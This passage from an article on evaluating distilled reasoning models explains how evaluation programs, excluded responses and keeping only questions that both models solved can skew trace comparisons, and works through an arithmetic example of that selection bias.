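The choice of evaluation program may also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two students of R1 with two common programs. One student scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both programs, while the second scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other. The programs can differ in their prompts and in how they extract answers, and three runs with each are too few to rule out chance. A researcher can isolate the effect of extraction by running both programs on the same saved responses.

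For every model, a sample of the responses marked wrong or unreadable is also worth reading. Soni left three of the 22 models out of the main ranking. Two wrote answers that looked like tool calls without properly calling a tool, and a formatting problem made the third produce invalid text. Soni reports these cases separately, so readers can judge whether leaving them out was reasonable.

### Questions that both models solved

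Researchers who compare traces often keep only the questions that both models answered correctly. This works for checking whether right answers rest on right steps, as in the medical audit described earlier. But it biases a general description of how the student reasons, because questions that both models solve are usually the easier ones. The Qwen teacher in Griot and colleagues' study wrote an average of 1,750 characters on simple arithmetic problems it solved and 18,734 on difficult science questions. If the student can solve only the arithmetic, the comparison will leave out the questions on which the teacher writes the most.

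The selection can also make two students look different when they aren't. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and the teacher solves them all. Two students both write 500 tokens on every easy question and 2,000 on every hard one. The first solves only the easy questions, so its traces in the comparison average 500 tokens. The second also solves 20 of the hard ones, so its average is

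(60 × 500 + 20 × 2,000) / 80 = 875 tokens

The second student appears to write 75% more than the first, although both write the same amount on every question. Measures of backtracking and step errors can be distorted in the same way, because these also tend to increase with difficulty. A better student could therefore seem to reason less carefully because more of its hard questions are included.

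Using only the questions that all the models solved removes this difference between the students, but it leaves an even easier set. To include the hard questions, researchers can compare the traces on every question and report results separately for those that both models solved, only one solved and neither solved.
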